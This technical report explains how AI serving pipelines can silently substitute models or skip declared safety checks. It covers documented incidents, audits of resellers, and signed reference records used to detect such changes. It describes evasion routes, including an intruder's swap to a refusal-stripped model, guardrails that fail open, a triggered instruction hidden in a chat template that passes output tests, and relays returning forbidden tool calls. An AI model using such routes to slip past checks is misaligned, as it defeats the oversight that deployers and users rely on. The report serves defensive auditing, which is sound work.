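# Detecting unauthorised model substitution and skipped safety checks in deployed AI pipelines

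## The parts of an AI pipeline and the ways they can be changed

Companies that build products on AI models rarely run the models themselves. They send each request to a service that does, often through an intermediary. The pipeline is everything that handles the request between the user and the final answer or action: the model, the software that picks a server for the request, the input and output filters, the permission checks on actions, and the logs.

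Model substitution means answering with a different model, or a different version of the model, from the one declared. A skipped check is a declared safety check that did not run, ran in altered form, or ran but had its result ignored. People who rely on a pipeline have trouble noticing either. A response usually includes a field with the model's name, but the service's operator fills it in. An answer that passed through a safety filter can also look identical to one that did not.

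Some providers substitute models to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, but answers with the 70-billion-parameter version. Other substitutions result from overloaded servers, software faults or intruders.

### One request through a customer-service agent

Suppose a shop (the deployer) runs a customer-service agent, a program in which a model can call tools as well as write text. A customer types, "My kettle arrived broken. Can I have my £40 back?" The shop's application adds a system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions ("Refund up to £50 without asking a manager"), and a list of tools the model may call. It sends all this to an endpoint, the network address for requests to a named model.

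That address often belongs to a relay, an intermediary that forwards requests to model providers and returns their answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay works, using the word "router" for it. The relay checks the shop's credential, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, passes the answer back and counts usage for billing. It has one encrypted connection to the shop and another to the provider, and handles everything in plain text between them, so its operator can read and alter the prompt, the tool list and the answer. The shop's agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

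Relays are common. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) surveyed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large relay service. Of the 25 for which a custom endpoint made sense, 23 let users supply their own credentials or choose such an endpoint. Attackers can also take over a relay run by an honest operator. Microsoft (2026) reported attacks on three kinds of AI infrastructure, including a gateway built with LiteLLM, a widely used relay program.

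The request goes from the relay to the host, the company whose machines run the model. The host may be the model's developer or a separate firm running weights that the developer published. A router at the host sends the request to one of many servers, and the shop cannot see which one. In the simplest case every server runs the same model in the same configuration, though the hardware can still differ. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

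An input filter checks the customer's message before the model runs. This filter is a guardrail, a separate check that can block or change an input, an output or a tool call. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, for example, describes classification models on Azure that score both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, rating each category on a four-step scale from "safe" to "high". The host runs that filter and the deployer configures it within limits. Other guardrails run at the relay or inside the deployer's own application.

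The host then uses a chat template to join the system prompt, the tool list and the customer's message into a single string. The template, which the developer designs, is a fixed pattern with markers for where each speaker's turn begins. The shop wrote the system prompt, but it cannot see the final string, so it cannot confirm that its £50 limit is still there.

### How the model produces the answer

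Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "kettle" might become two tokens, "ket" and "tle". Each token has a number in the model's fixed vocabulary. The model uses its weights, the numbers that training produced, to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token based on the tokens so far.

Suppose the answer so far reads "Your refund is", and only three tokens are in the running: "approved" with a logit of 3, "pending" with 2 and "late" with 0. The software converts logits z into probabilities p with the formula

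p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting for how far the choice may stray from the top score. At T = 1 the three tokens get 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. At T = 0.5 "approved" rises to about 88%, and at temperature zero the software simply takes the highest score every time. Many services also cut off the unlikely tail, a method known as top-p sampling. Anthropic typically keeps only the leading tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999.

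At any temperature above zero, the software uses a random number to pick the next token. A random seed is the starting value for the generator that produces these numbers, and the same seed gives the same sequence. If the first number is 0.81, it exceeds the 0.705 probability of "approved", so the software picks "pending" instead. Repeating the run with the same seed and identical probabilities gives "pending" again.

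Identical probabilities are hard to reproduce because they depend on how precisely the machine stores and multiplies numbers. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. This happened because some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and the two precisions sometimes gave different tokens the highest probability.

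Hosts also lower precision on purpose. Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so a weight of 0.7312 might become 0.75. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) describes as having 552 billion parameters, would fill about 1,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 276 at 4 bits. Low precision does not by itself mean that someone has degraded the model. vLLM's serving guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists the published weights as a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, with a few parts at 16 bits, so the original version of this model already uses low precision.

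The developer sets the weights, the host chooses what precision to load them at, and the deployer usually picks the temperature. Anyone can download and inspect published weights, but this does not let them inspect the copy in the host's memory.

### From the answer to the refund

An output filter checks the finished answer, which then goes back through the relay to the shop. The answer has two parts, which Luo and colleagues write as r = (x, c), where x is the text for the customer and c is the part that the agent executes, regardless of x. Here, c is an instruction to refund £40 on order 4417. The shop's own tool-permission check allows the refund because it is within the £50 limit, and the payment goes out.

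Each party writes its own log. The shop can read its own log but normally not the relay's or the host's. Whoever administers an ordinary log can also edit it, so a log kept by one party alone is weak evidence against that party.

Much of the work on detection relies on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value that software computes from a file of any size, and it is infeasible to find two files with the same hash. If the shop keeps the hash of its system prompt and someone later changes "£50" to "£500", the hash of the new version will not match. A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose the host signs "refund £40 on order 4417" and the relay changes £40 to £49. The shop's permission check would still pass, since £49 is under the limit, but the signature check would fail.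 A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true, because a host can sign a false model name.

### Categories of tampering

The table groups the possible changes by the part they affect. "Tampering" here includes accidents, since an accident and an attack can leave the same trace.

| Change | Example in the shop's pipeline | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | A 70-billion-parameter model answers in place of a 405-billion one | Different style and token probabilities; different hash of the weights |
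| Same model at lower precision | The host loads a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model | Small shifts in token probabilities; different hash |
| Altered weights | Someone modifies the model so that it stops refusing | Different hash; changed behaviour, perhaps on a few topics only |
| Changed prompt, template or sampling | The refund limit drops out of the system prompt | Hash of the weights still matches; token counts or probabilities do not fit the declared settings |
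| Partial substitution | One request in twenty goes to a cheaper model | The traces of substitution, on that share of requests only |
| Guardrail removed | Someone switches off the output filter | No verdict in the response or the log |
| Guardrail weakened | The filter now blocks only "high" severity | Verdicts present, but the filter's configuration differs from the declared one |
| Guardrail bypassed by another route | A second program calls the model without the filter | A model call in the host's log with no matching filter call |
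| Guardrail failing open | The filter times out and the answer goes out anyway | An error code where the verdict should be |
| Verdict ignored | The filter flags an answer and the customer still gets it | A "flagged" verdict beside a delivered answer |
| Answer or tool call rewritten in transit | A £40 refund becomes £49 | The host's copy and the shop's copy differ; a signature, if there is one, fails |
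| Log edited | The entry for the refund disappears | None in an ordinary log; otherwise a mismatch with a hash or copy that someone else holds |

The host or the relay holds most of these traces. The shop gets the answer, sometimes token probabilities, and whatever filter verdicts the host chooses to return.

Several of the guardrail rows describe ordinary product settings. A guardrail can crash or time out, so its designers must decide whether it then fails closed, which stops the request, or fails open, which lets the request through unchecked. Microsoft's Azure filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error entry in the response with the message "The contents are not filtered", which the application has to look for.

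The default response to a guardrail failure can vary even within a single product. LiteLLM supports guardrails from several vendors. In LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a timeout or an unusable score lets the request proceed by default, and the log records "guardrail_failed_to_respond". In LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, the default is to return an error when the guardrail is unreachable. The deployer can reverse either default. If a filter fails closed, an outage in it also takes down the shop's customer service. If it fails open, the service keeps running, but requests go unchecked during the outage, even if the shop lists "input filter" among its safeguards.

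A pipeline can also be set to ignore a verdict. The gateway software agentgateway offers "reject", which blocks flagged content, and "audit", which records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged. Microsoft has a similar "Annotate only" mode, as well as a "No filters" mode, and requires customers to get approval for either. These modes have legitimate uses, such as testing a new filter before relying on it. Responses in "Annotate only" mode still include verdicts, so an auditor who checks only that verdicts are present will miss that nothing acts on them.

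Some guardrails run only when the caller requests them. Since 13 November 2026, DeepSeek has offered developers a safety check on inputs and outputs, which runs when the request enables a parameter, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). If anything between the shop and DeepSeek removes that parameter, the check does not run. On Amazon's Bedrock service, a caller with permission to use a model could also leave out the guardrail. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* tells administrators to look for this gap, which an access rule can close. AWS (2025), in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, introduced a condition that makes Bedrock reject any model call that does not name the required guardrail.

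### What makes a change unauthorised

Any of the changes in the table can be authorised. A host may lower precision, reroute traffic or run a filter in audit mode if it said it would and the customer agreed. The natural standard for judging whether a change is authorised is a reference record, a signed statement of which model, settings and checks are supposed to run and which deviations are allowed. Let R(t) contain every set-up that the record in force at time t permits, and let s be the set-up that handled a request at that time. The request was authorised if and only if s is in R(t).

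Cai and colleagues use a different standard, which suits statistical testing. They call a provider honest if, for every prompt x, the probability of each answer y is the same as under the declared model:

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

This equation is too strict as a definition of authorised service, because switching to a new model breaks it even if the customer agreed to the switch. It is also too loose, because it covers only answers, not what the agent may do with them. A host can therefore satisfy it while the tool-permission check is off.

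Four cases test the definition.

The hosting platform CloudBase (2026) told customers that it was withdrawing a model. Anyone who had not changed the model name in their code by 27 September 2026 would move automatically to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, at that model's price. This disclosed fallback is a substitution, because requests under the old name go to a different model. It is authorised for customers whose terms allow changes by notice, but the notice binds only the people it reached. A shop that buys through a relay has its agreement with the relay. If the relay keeps advertising the old model, the shop is getting an undeclared substitute, even though the host disclosed the change to its own customers.

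Whether a substitution is authorised can also change over time. DeepSeek announced in September 2026 that from the 14th all requests for its V4 Pro model would go to V4.1 Flash. After users objected, it reversed the decision and kept V4 Pro running. An auditor relying on the original announcement would wrongly accept that substitution as authorised.

**A silent update.** On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek replaced the weights behind the name "deepseek-flash". Callers did not have to change anything, and a program using the name would have had no signal that the model was new. The update falls within what DeepSeek declared, because it published the change and describes the name as a pointer to the latest version. If a host promises the September weights by date and serves the October ones, it breaks its declaration, even though the October weights score higher on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark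 (77.0 against 74.2). A hospital or bank that tested the September version would then be getting a model it had not tested.

**A load-balancing error.** In August 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic did not mean to degrade the service, but it had neither declared nor wanted this configuration for those requests, so the change was unauthorised under the definition.

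In November 2026 an intruder broke into the hosting company Prime Intellect and replaced a model with a copy that kept the original's capability scores but almost none of its refusals, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026). The change was clearly unauthorised, and the host was a victim along with its customers.

The definition leaves out intent, for reasons the last two cases illustrate. An auditor can establish that a request reached the wrong server, but usually needs the host's cooperation to find out why. A customer whose safety filter was off also has the same exposure whether the cause was fraud or a typing error. Intent still matters a great deal for assigning blame and deciding what to do next.

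If a host advertises a model by name without stating its precision, it is unclear whether serving an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model is a substitution. Cai and colleagues count it as one, but the host could reply that it never promised a number of bits. The declaration is probably too vague to settle the question, and customers who care about precision should get it in writing.

### Why behaviour alone seldom settles the question

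An outside auditor who has only the answers must use statistical tests to detect deviations. The quality of such a test is measured by its false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags an honest service, and its power, which is the probability that it flags a service that deviates. If an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 deviate, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the test will flag about 8 of the deviating endpoints and about 50 of the honest ones, so most of its alarms will be false.

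A test's power to detect model substitution depends on how much the substitute differs from the original. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four full-precision models from those of their quantised copies, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the level of chance. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling entirely different models apart.

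Detection also depends on how many requests the change affects. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's early misrouting, an auditor who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server (0.992 to the power of 100). In practice the requests would not have been independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing wrong, so their reports conflicted. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two unrelated bugs in the same weeks added to the confusion.

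Skipped checks are even harder to infer from answers. On a harmless request, such as the one about the kettle, the customer gets the same reply with or without a working filter. Only a request that the filter should block can reveal the difference, and even then the model itself may refuse when the filter is off.

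## Documented cases and measured frequency

Nobody has a figure for how common model substitution is across the whole market. The evidence comes mostly from companies that wrote up their own incidents and from researchers who bought access to services and tested them. The companies can see which model ran, but they decide what to publish. The researchers can see only the answers, the bills and whatever else a service sends back.

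### The break-in at Prime Intellect

An intruder at Prime Intellect replaced a deployment behind the company's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash endpoint at 01:24 UTC on 8 November 2026. The substitute answered requests until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, just over 53 hours later. It was an "abliterated" copy of the same model, with weights modified to reduce or remove refusals. Anyone could download these weights, so the intruder did not need to know how to make them. The chat template, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and the serving configuration did not change.

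Prime Intellect later tested the modified weights. They did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customer-service tasks. An agent like the shop's would have gone on issuing refunds as competently as before. Refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared:

| Set of harmful requests | Number of requests | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the substitute |
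|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A customer monitoring the endpoint with capability benchmarks would have found nothing wrong, but a few harmful test requests would have revealed the change if they had reached the affected deployment. Prime Intellect did not say in its notice what share of the endpoint's traffic that deployment handled, or how it discovered the swap.

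The company keeps no logs of requests, which protects customers' privacy but prevents it from identifying the requests that the original model would have refused. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder had recorded prompts or answers. The company contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period, which is possible only if the customers saved them.

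Prime Intellect published its notice on 19 November, nine days after the substitution ended, on a web page tagged to be left out of search results. Other hosts may have had similar break-ins and told only their customers, or never noticed them.

### Shadow APIs in academic research

People who cannot afford a model at its developer's price, or who live where the developer does not sell it, often turn to resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of reseller, which they call shadow APIs. These sell access to proprietary models using their own credentials and do not document where requests go. Relays that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter, are excluded.

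The researchers started with papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024. They found 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found more code and more services, bringing the total to 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17. Four services have since shut down, so nobody can now test what they were serving.

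Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each claimed to offer the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to fixed questions with the typical answers of many known models. The test matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but poorly.

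Random error is unlikely to explain all of this. The researchers also tried the test on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three not, and its false-alarm rate was 3%. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm. Some mismatches also fit an obvious motive. At one service, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download and run. At two services, the answers sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled those of its non-reasoning version.

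Other mismatches are harder to explain as fraud. In four of the 11, the match was to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would be unlikely to do this to save money. The test may have confused closely related models, or the reseller may have pointed an old name at a newer model. The test also matches every endpoint to a model on a fixed list, so it misidentifies any model that isn't listed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. This is fairly strong evidence that they were not serving an unmodified GPT-5, but weaker evidence that they were serving GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues write that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that it does not establish what the operator intended.

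The audit also found that a cheap substitute can pass an ordinary benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the substitute Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. Their scores differed widely only on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were the opposite. The fingerprint test identified the model as genuine at all three services, but their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, averaged 36.95%, against 83.82% through Google's own API. The three services also matched the official API's answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may all have bought from one source or altered requests in the same way, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

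These results cover three services, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested more services and retested them. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both through 20 relays, ten of which charged less than the developers and ten the same or more. They found the relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. For most of the sample, they required an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of at most $15. They also added more cheap relays after seeing pilot results. The sample is therefore not random, and it excludes parts of the market where problems might be more common, such as relays that accept only cryptocurrency.

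For each model, the researchers selected 25 questions that the official version answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the developer's API, and flagged the relay if the difference in accuracy was larger than chance would readily explain.

They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 7% of the time, so the study does not establish that cheap relays are worse. The flags also cover very different cases. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while Anthropic's API answered all of them correctly. They flagged another for scoring 93.6% on the Astra questions, when the official score was 99.2%.

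A relay can reduce accuracy without changing the model. One of the flagged relays appeared to wrap each request in a coding tool's instructions. In a pilot, Opus 5 went from 6 correct answers out of 40 to 20 when the researchers removed an explicit instruction about refusing, which suggests how much instructions can affect accuracy. Another relay remained flagged only if refusals counted as wrong answers.

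A relay that the test does not flag may still be substituting another model for some requests. The researchers simulated this by mixing real Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. The test flagged only 4% of the simulations when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and 77.7% when Luna supplied half.

Between 11 and 18 days after the first round, Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 35 combinations of relay and model:

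| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Flag in both rounds | 9 |
| Flag in the first round only | 5 |
| Flag in the second round only | 2 |
| No flag in either round | 19 |

Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than nine percentage points, so ordinary variation may explain them. The researchers did not test the official APIs against themselves in the same way, so they cannot tell how often a flag would change while the service stayed the same.

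The evidence is more suggestive for one of the newly flagged relays, which charged the official price. It matched Astra in the first round but fell about 25 points behind it in the second. Some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX had not happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This looks like partial substitution, with some requests going to a model trained on older data, though the researchers could not identify that model. A customer who tested the relay only once, before signing up, would have had no reason to avoid it.

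Wu and colleagues also looked for changes that accuracy scores would miss. They screened 3,332 answers to ordinary requests for code and set-up instructions, and confirmed no case in which a relay had inserted a malicious package, command or link. The requests involved no real credentials or long conversations, so the screening would not have detected an attacker who waits for something worth stealing.

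The researchers did find a restriction that failed. A request can forbid the model to call tools, but in the first round four relays returned 30 tool calls anyway, 24 of them from one relay. The official APIs returned none, and no relay did so in the second round. The tool was a dummy and the researchers never ran the calls, but for the shop the equivalent would be a refund instruction in reply to a request that permitted only text. The relays may have altered the request, the model may have failed to follow it, or an error may have occurred in translating between formats. Whatever the cause, an application can protect itself by refusing to run any call it did not permit.

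Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one Astra question, the official count was 36 tokens, and two relays reported 4,416. A long hidden system prompt or false accounting would produce such a difference. The researchers could track the account balance at only one of the five relays, where the customer paid for the extra tokens.

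In the first round, Wu and colleagues flagged nine of the 20 relays (45%) for an accuracy gap on at least one of two models. In the shadow-API audit, Zhang and colleagues found that 45.83% of the endpoints they tested, at three services, gave answers that matched the wrong model. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, and neither is an estimate of the share of resellers that substitute models. Together, the studies make it unlikely that undeclared differences are rare among the kinds of reseller they tested.

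### Accidents and announced changes

Customers who buy directly from a developer can also get something other than what they expected. How common a fault looks depends on whether one counts requests or users. The routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 affected at most 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests to the same model was much lower on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

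The two other bugs that Anthropic found in those weeks were in the software that runs the model, so checking a hash of the weights would have caught neither. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Engineers exposed this bug when they removed an earlier workaround that had been hiding it. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

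Privacy protections slowed the investigation, much as they limited what Prime Intellect could reconstruct. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, so engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

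DeepSeek announced on 9 September that it would reroute V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash. The next day it postponed the change to the 14th, and on the 11th it cancelled the change before it took effect, according to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Customers would have paid V4.1 Flash's lower price, which the cloud company Yotta Labs calculated in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) as $1.20 per million output tokens at peak hours, instead of $3.96. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash scored higher than V4 Pro on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE (74.2 to 62.7) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (36.8 to 42.7).

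DeepSeek retired its older V4 Flash model and began sending requests under that name to V4.1 Flash, a change it disclosed in its launch notice of 10 September. Developers who missed the notice would see no error, and their logs would still record the retired model's name.

When a filter detects sensitive content in a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system forwards the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report adds that the system tells the user about the switch and names the model that answered in the response. An auditor who sends harmful requests to a Fable 5 endpoint may therefore get answers from Opus 4.8, and a test that compares them with Fable's usual answers could wrongly report an unauthorised substitution. At Anthropic's own endpoint, the model name in the response would show which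 model answered, but a relay can rewrite that field.

Some deviations are disclosed defaults that customers can easily overlook. 商傳媒 reports that OpenRouter allows quantised versions of models by default, and that users must opt out to avoid them. A customer who never opens that setting may get a lower-precision copy without OpenRouter breaching its terms.

### Missing safety checks

There is much less evidence on skipped checks. The refusals that disappeared at Prime Intellect came from the model itself, not a separate guardrail, and neither market study tested whether a declared filter had run.

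Zhang and colleagues also sent the three shadow APIs jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With one attack on GPT-5-mini, a shadow API's answers had a harmfulness score of 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official API. By contrast, with an attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reverses the letters of a request, the official API scored 0.90 and the shadow APIs about 0.67. The lower score could mean that the resellers had added a filter or that their model was worse at reading reversed text. An answer had to be both valid and harmful to score highly, so misreading the request would also lower the score. Safety researchers who used these services could have reported Gemini as safer than it was.

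A dispute around the US midterm elections of November 2026 was about whether safeguards had been active. NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). In October, 14% of all answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

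## Recording what is supposed to run

To find out whether a pipeline has changed, an auditor has to compare what is running with a description of what should be running. Reading the answers more carefully is a poor substitute. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built agents on fairly small open-weight models and altered one part at a time, such as the model, the system prompt or the tool list. A simple rule-based grader accepted 88.6% of the altered agents' answers, and GPT-5-nano, a more capable grader, accepted 94.1%. GPT-5-nano accepted more because it was better at recognising correct answers, and the researchers had designed the alterations to keep answers correct. When they told it to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of the answers from unaltered agents and 52.6% of those from agents with an altered prompt.

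Some alterations leave no trace in the answers to test prompts. Let ε be the average difference between the answer probabilities of the original and altered agents on those prompts, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Su and colleagues prove that after N independent requests, any test satisfies

power − false-alarm rate ≤ N × ε

With ε = 0.001 and 100 requests, a test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. With ε = 0, the test is no better than guessing. One experiment came close to ε = 0 by hiding an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a certain trigger appeared. The altered agent made the same decisions as the original on ordinary test prompts, but 81% of its answers to 58 prompts with the trigger were harmful. Comparing the prompt's hash with the recorded hash revealed the change and required no requests to the agent.

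### The fields of a reference record

A hash comparison finds changes only in the parts that the record covers. Su and colleagues left the temperature out of their record, and when they raised it from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed while every hash still matched. They also hid the triggered instruction in the chat template, which the record did not cover either, and that version passed both the output tests and the hash comparison.

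Suppose the shop's host runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The September and October releases have the same configuration file and tokenizer, according to vLLM, so only a hash of the weights distinguishes them. Neither release includes a chat-template file. The serving software assembles the prompt, so the record also needs a hash of the container image, the package that contains that software.

Precision needs its own field, because a host can load a 16-bit file and convert it to 8 bits in memory without changing the file. The model also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, and this cache has its own precision. vLLM's set-up for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips stores it at 8 bits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify a model's outputs, counts an 8-bit cache as a misconfiguration when the specification calls for higher precision. An 8-bit cache can therefore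 be correct at one host and a deviation at another.

It is safest to hash the final text of the system prompt, as the model receives it. If part of that text changes from day to day, such as the date, the record can hold a hash of the fixed text and a rule for filling in the rest.

The record should give sampling settings as numbers, because the same label can mean different things in different services. DeepSeek's API and vLLM both accept "high" as a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. "High" means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's API and 50 in vLLM.

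The record needs each guardrail's version, threshold and position, and a rule for what happens when the guardrail fails. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents, guardrails can run at four points: on the input, before a tool call, after a tool call and on the output. They run in order and stop at the first refusal, so later guardrails in that chain don't check the refused request. An auditor who doesn't know the order could mistake this for a skipped check.

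The last fields list the allowed fallbacks and the people who may change each part. Here is a short record for the shop, with invented hashes and guardrail versions:

| Field | Recorded value | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, hash 3fa9… | Host and shop together |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Hash 81c0… | Host and shop together |
| Serving software, including prompt encoding | vLLM 0.31.0, image hash 9e42… | Host, after notice to the shop |
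| Precision | Weights as published; cache at 8 bits | Host and shop together |
| Hardware | Four H200 chips or two B200 chips | Host, within this list |
| System prompt and tool list | Hashes 52bd… and c716… | Shop, with two managers' signatures |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, reasoning effort 25 | Shop |
| Input filter 2.3 | Before the model; blocks "medium" and above; fails closed | Host and shop together |
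| Output filter 2.3 | Before the answer leaves the host; blocks "medium" and above; fails closed | Host and shop together |
| Refund check 1.8 | Before each refund; £50 limit; fails closed | Shop, with two managers' signatures |
| Fallback | September weights, for at most 24 hours; the response must name them | Host and shop together |
| Validity | From 1 December 2026 until a new signed record replaces this one | Host and shop together |

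The host signs the fields it controls and the shop signs the rest. They should use public-key signatures, because with a shared secret key either party could forge the other's entries, and an outside auditor would need that key to check them.

A hash also changes when someone makes a harmless edit. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without affecting any of the agent's decisions, and the hash comparison still failed. A mismatch therefore means someone needs to review that part, and the column listing who may change it shows whom to ask.

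### Signing the files and checking them at load time

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how to sign a model's files. The publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest has a fixed format, so the same contents always produce the same bytes. To verify a model, the host checks that it trusts the signer and that the signature is valid. It then recomputes the hash of every model file on its disk, and verification fails if any hash differs from the one in the manifest.

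Hashing each file separately lets a machine process many files at once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes up about 511 gigabytes, so hashing it in one stream at 2 gigabytes a second would take more than four minutes.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for this procedure in June 2025. One signature, stored in its own file, can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer together (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A publisher can sign with a conventional key or through Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because it prevents a publisher from secretly giving different users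 different versions.

Checking who signed the weights matters as much as checking that the signature is valid. The intruder at Prime Intellect could have signed the modified weights with their own key, and a host that accepted any valid signature would have loaded them. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM account.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. The practice is still rare elsewhere. The abstract of the DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) says that people sign and verify container images but "almost never" AI models. If a developer does not sign its weights, a host can hash and sign them on arrival. This can reveal later changes to the files, but not changes made before they arrived.

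Serving software needs a different kind of evidence, because the host often builds it from many sources. A provenance statement is a signed record of how a file was made and from what inputs. DevOpsCube's *Container Image Signing and Attestations in Kubernetes (Complete Guide)* teaches a set-up in which an automated build system creates the container image, writes the statement and signs both with the same key. An intruder who controls that build system can therefore produce a bad image with a valid statement.

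Signatures have an effect only if something rejects files that fail the check. Many hosts run their services on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across many servers. In Kubernetes, an admission controller reviews each request to start a workload and can reject any workload whose container image fails the signature policy (Kubernetes, 2023). The payments company Block uses such a rule to enforce the integrity and provenance of its software.

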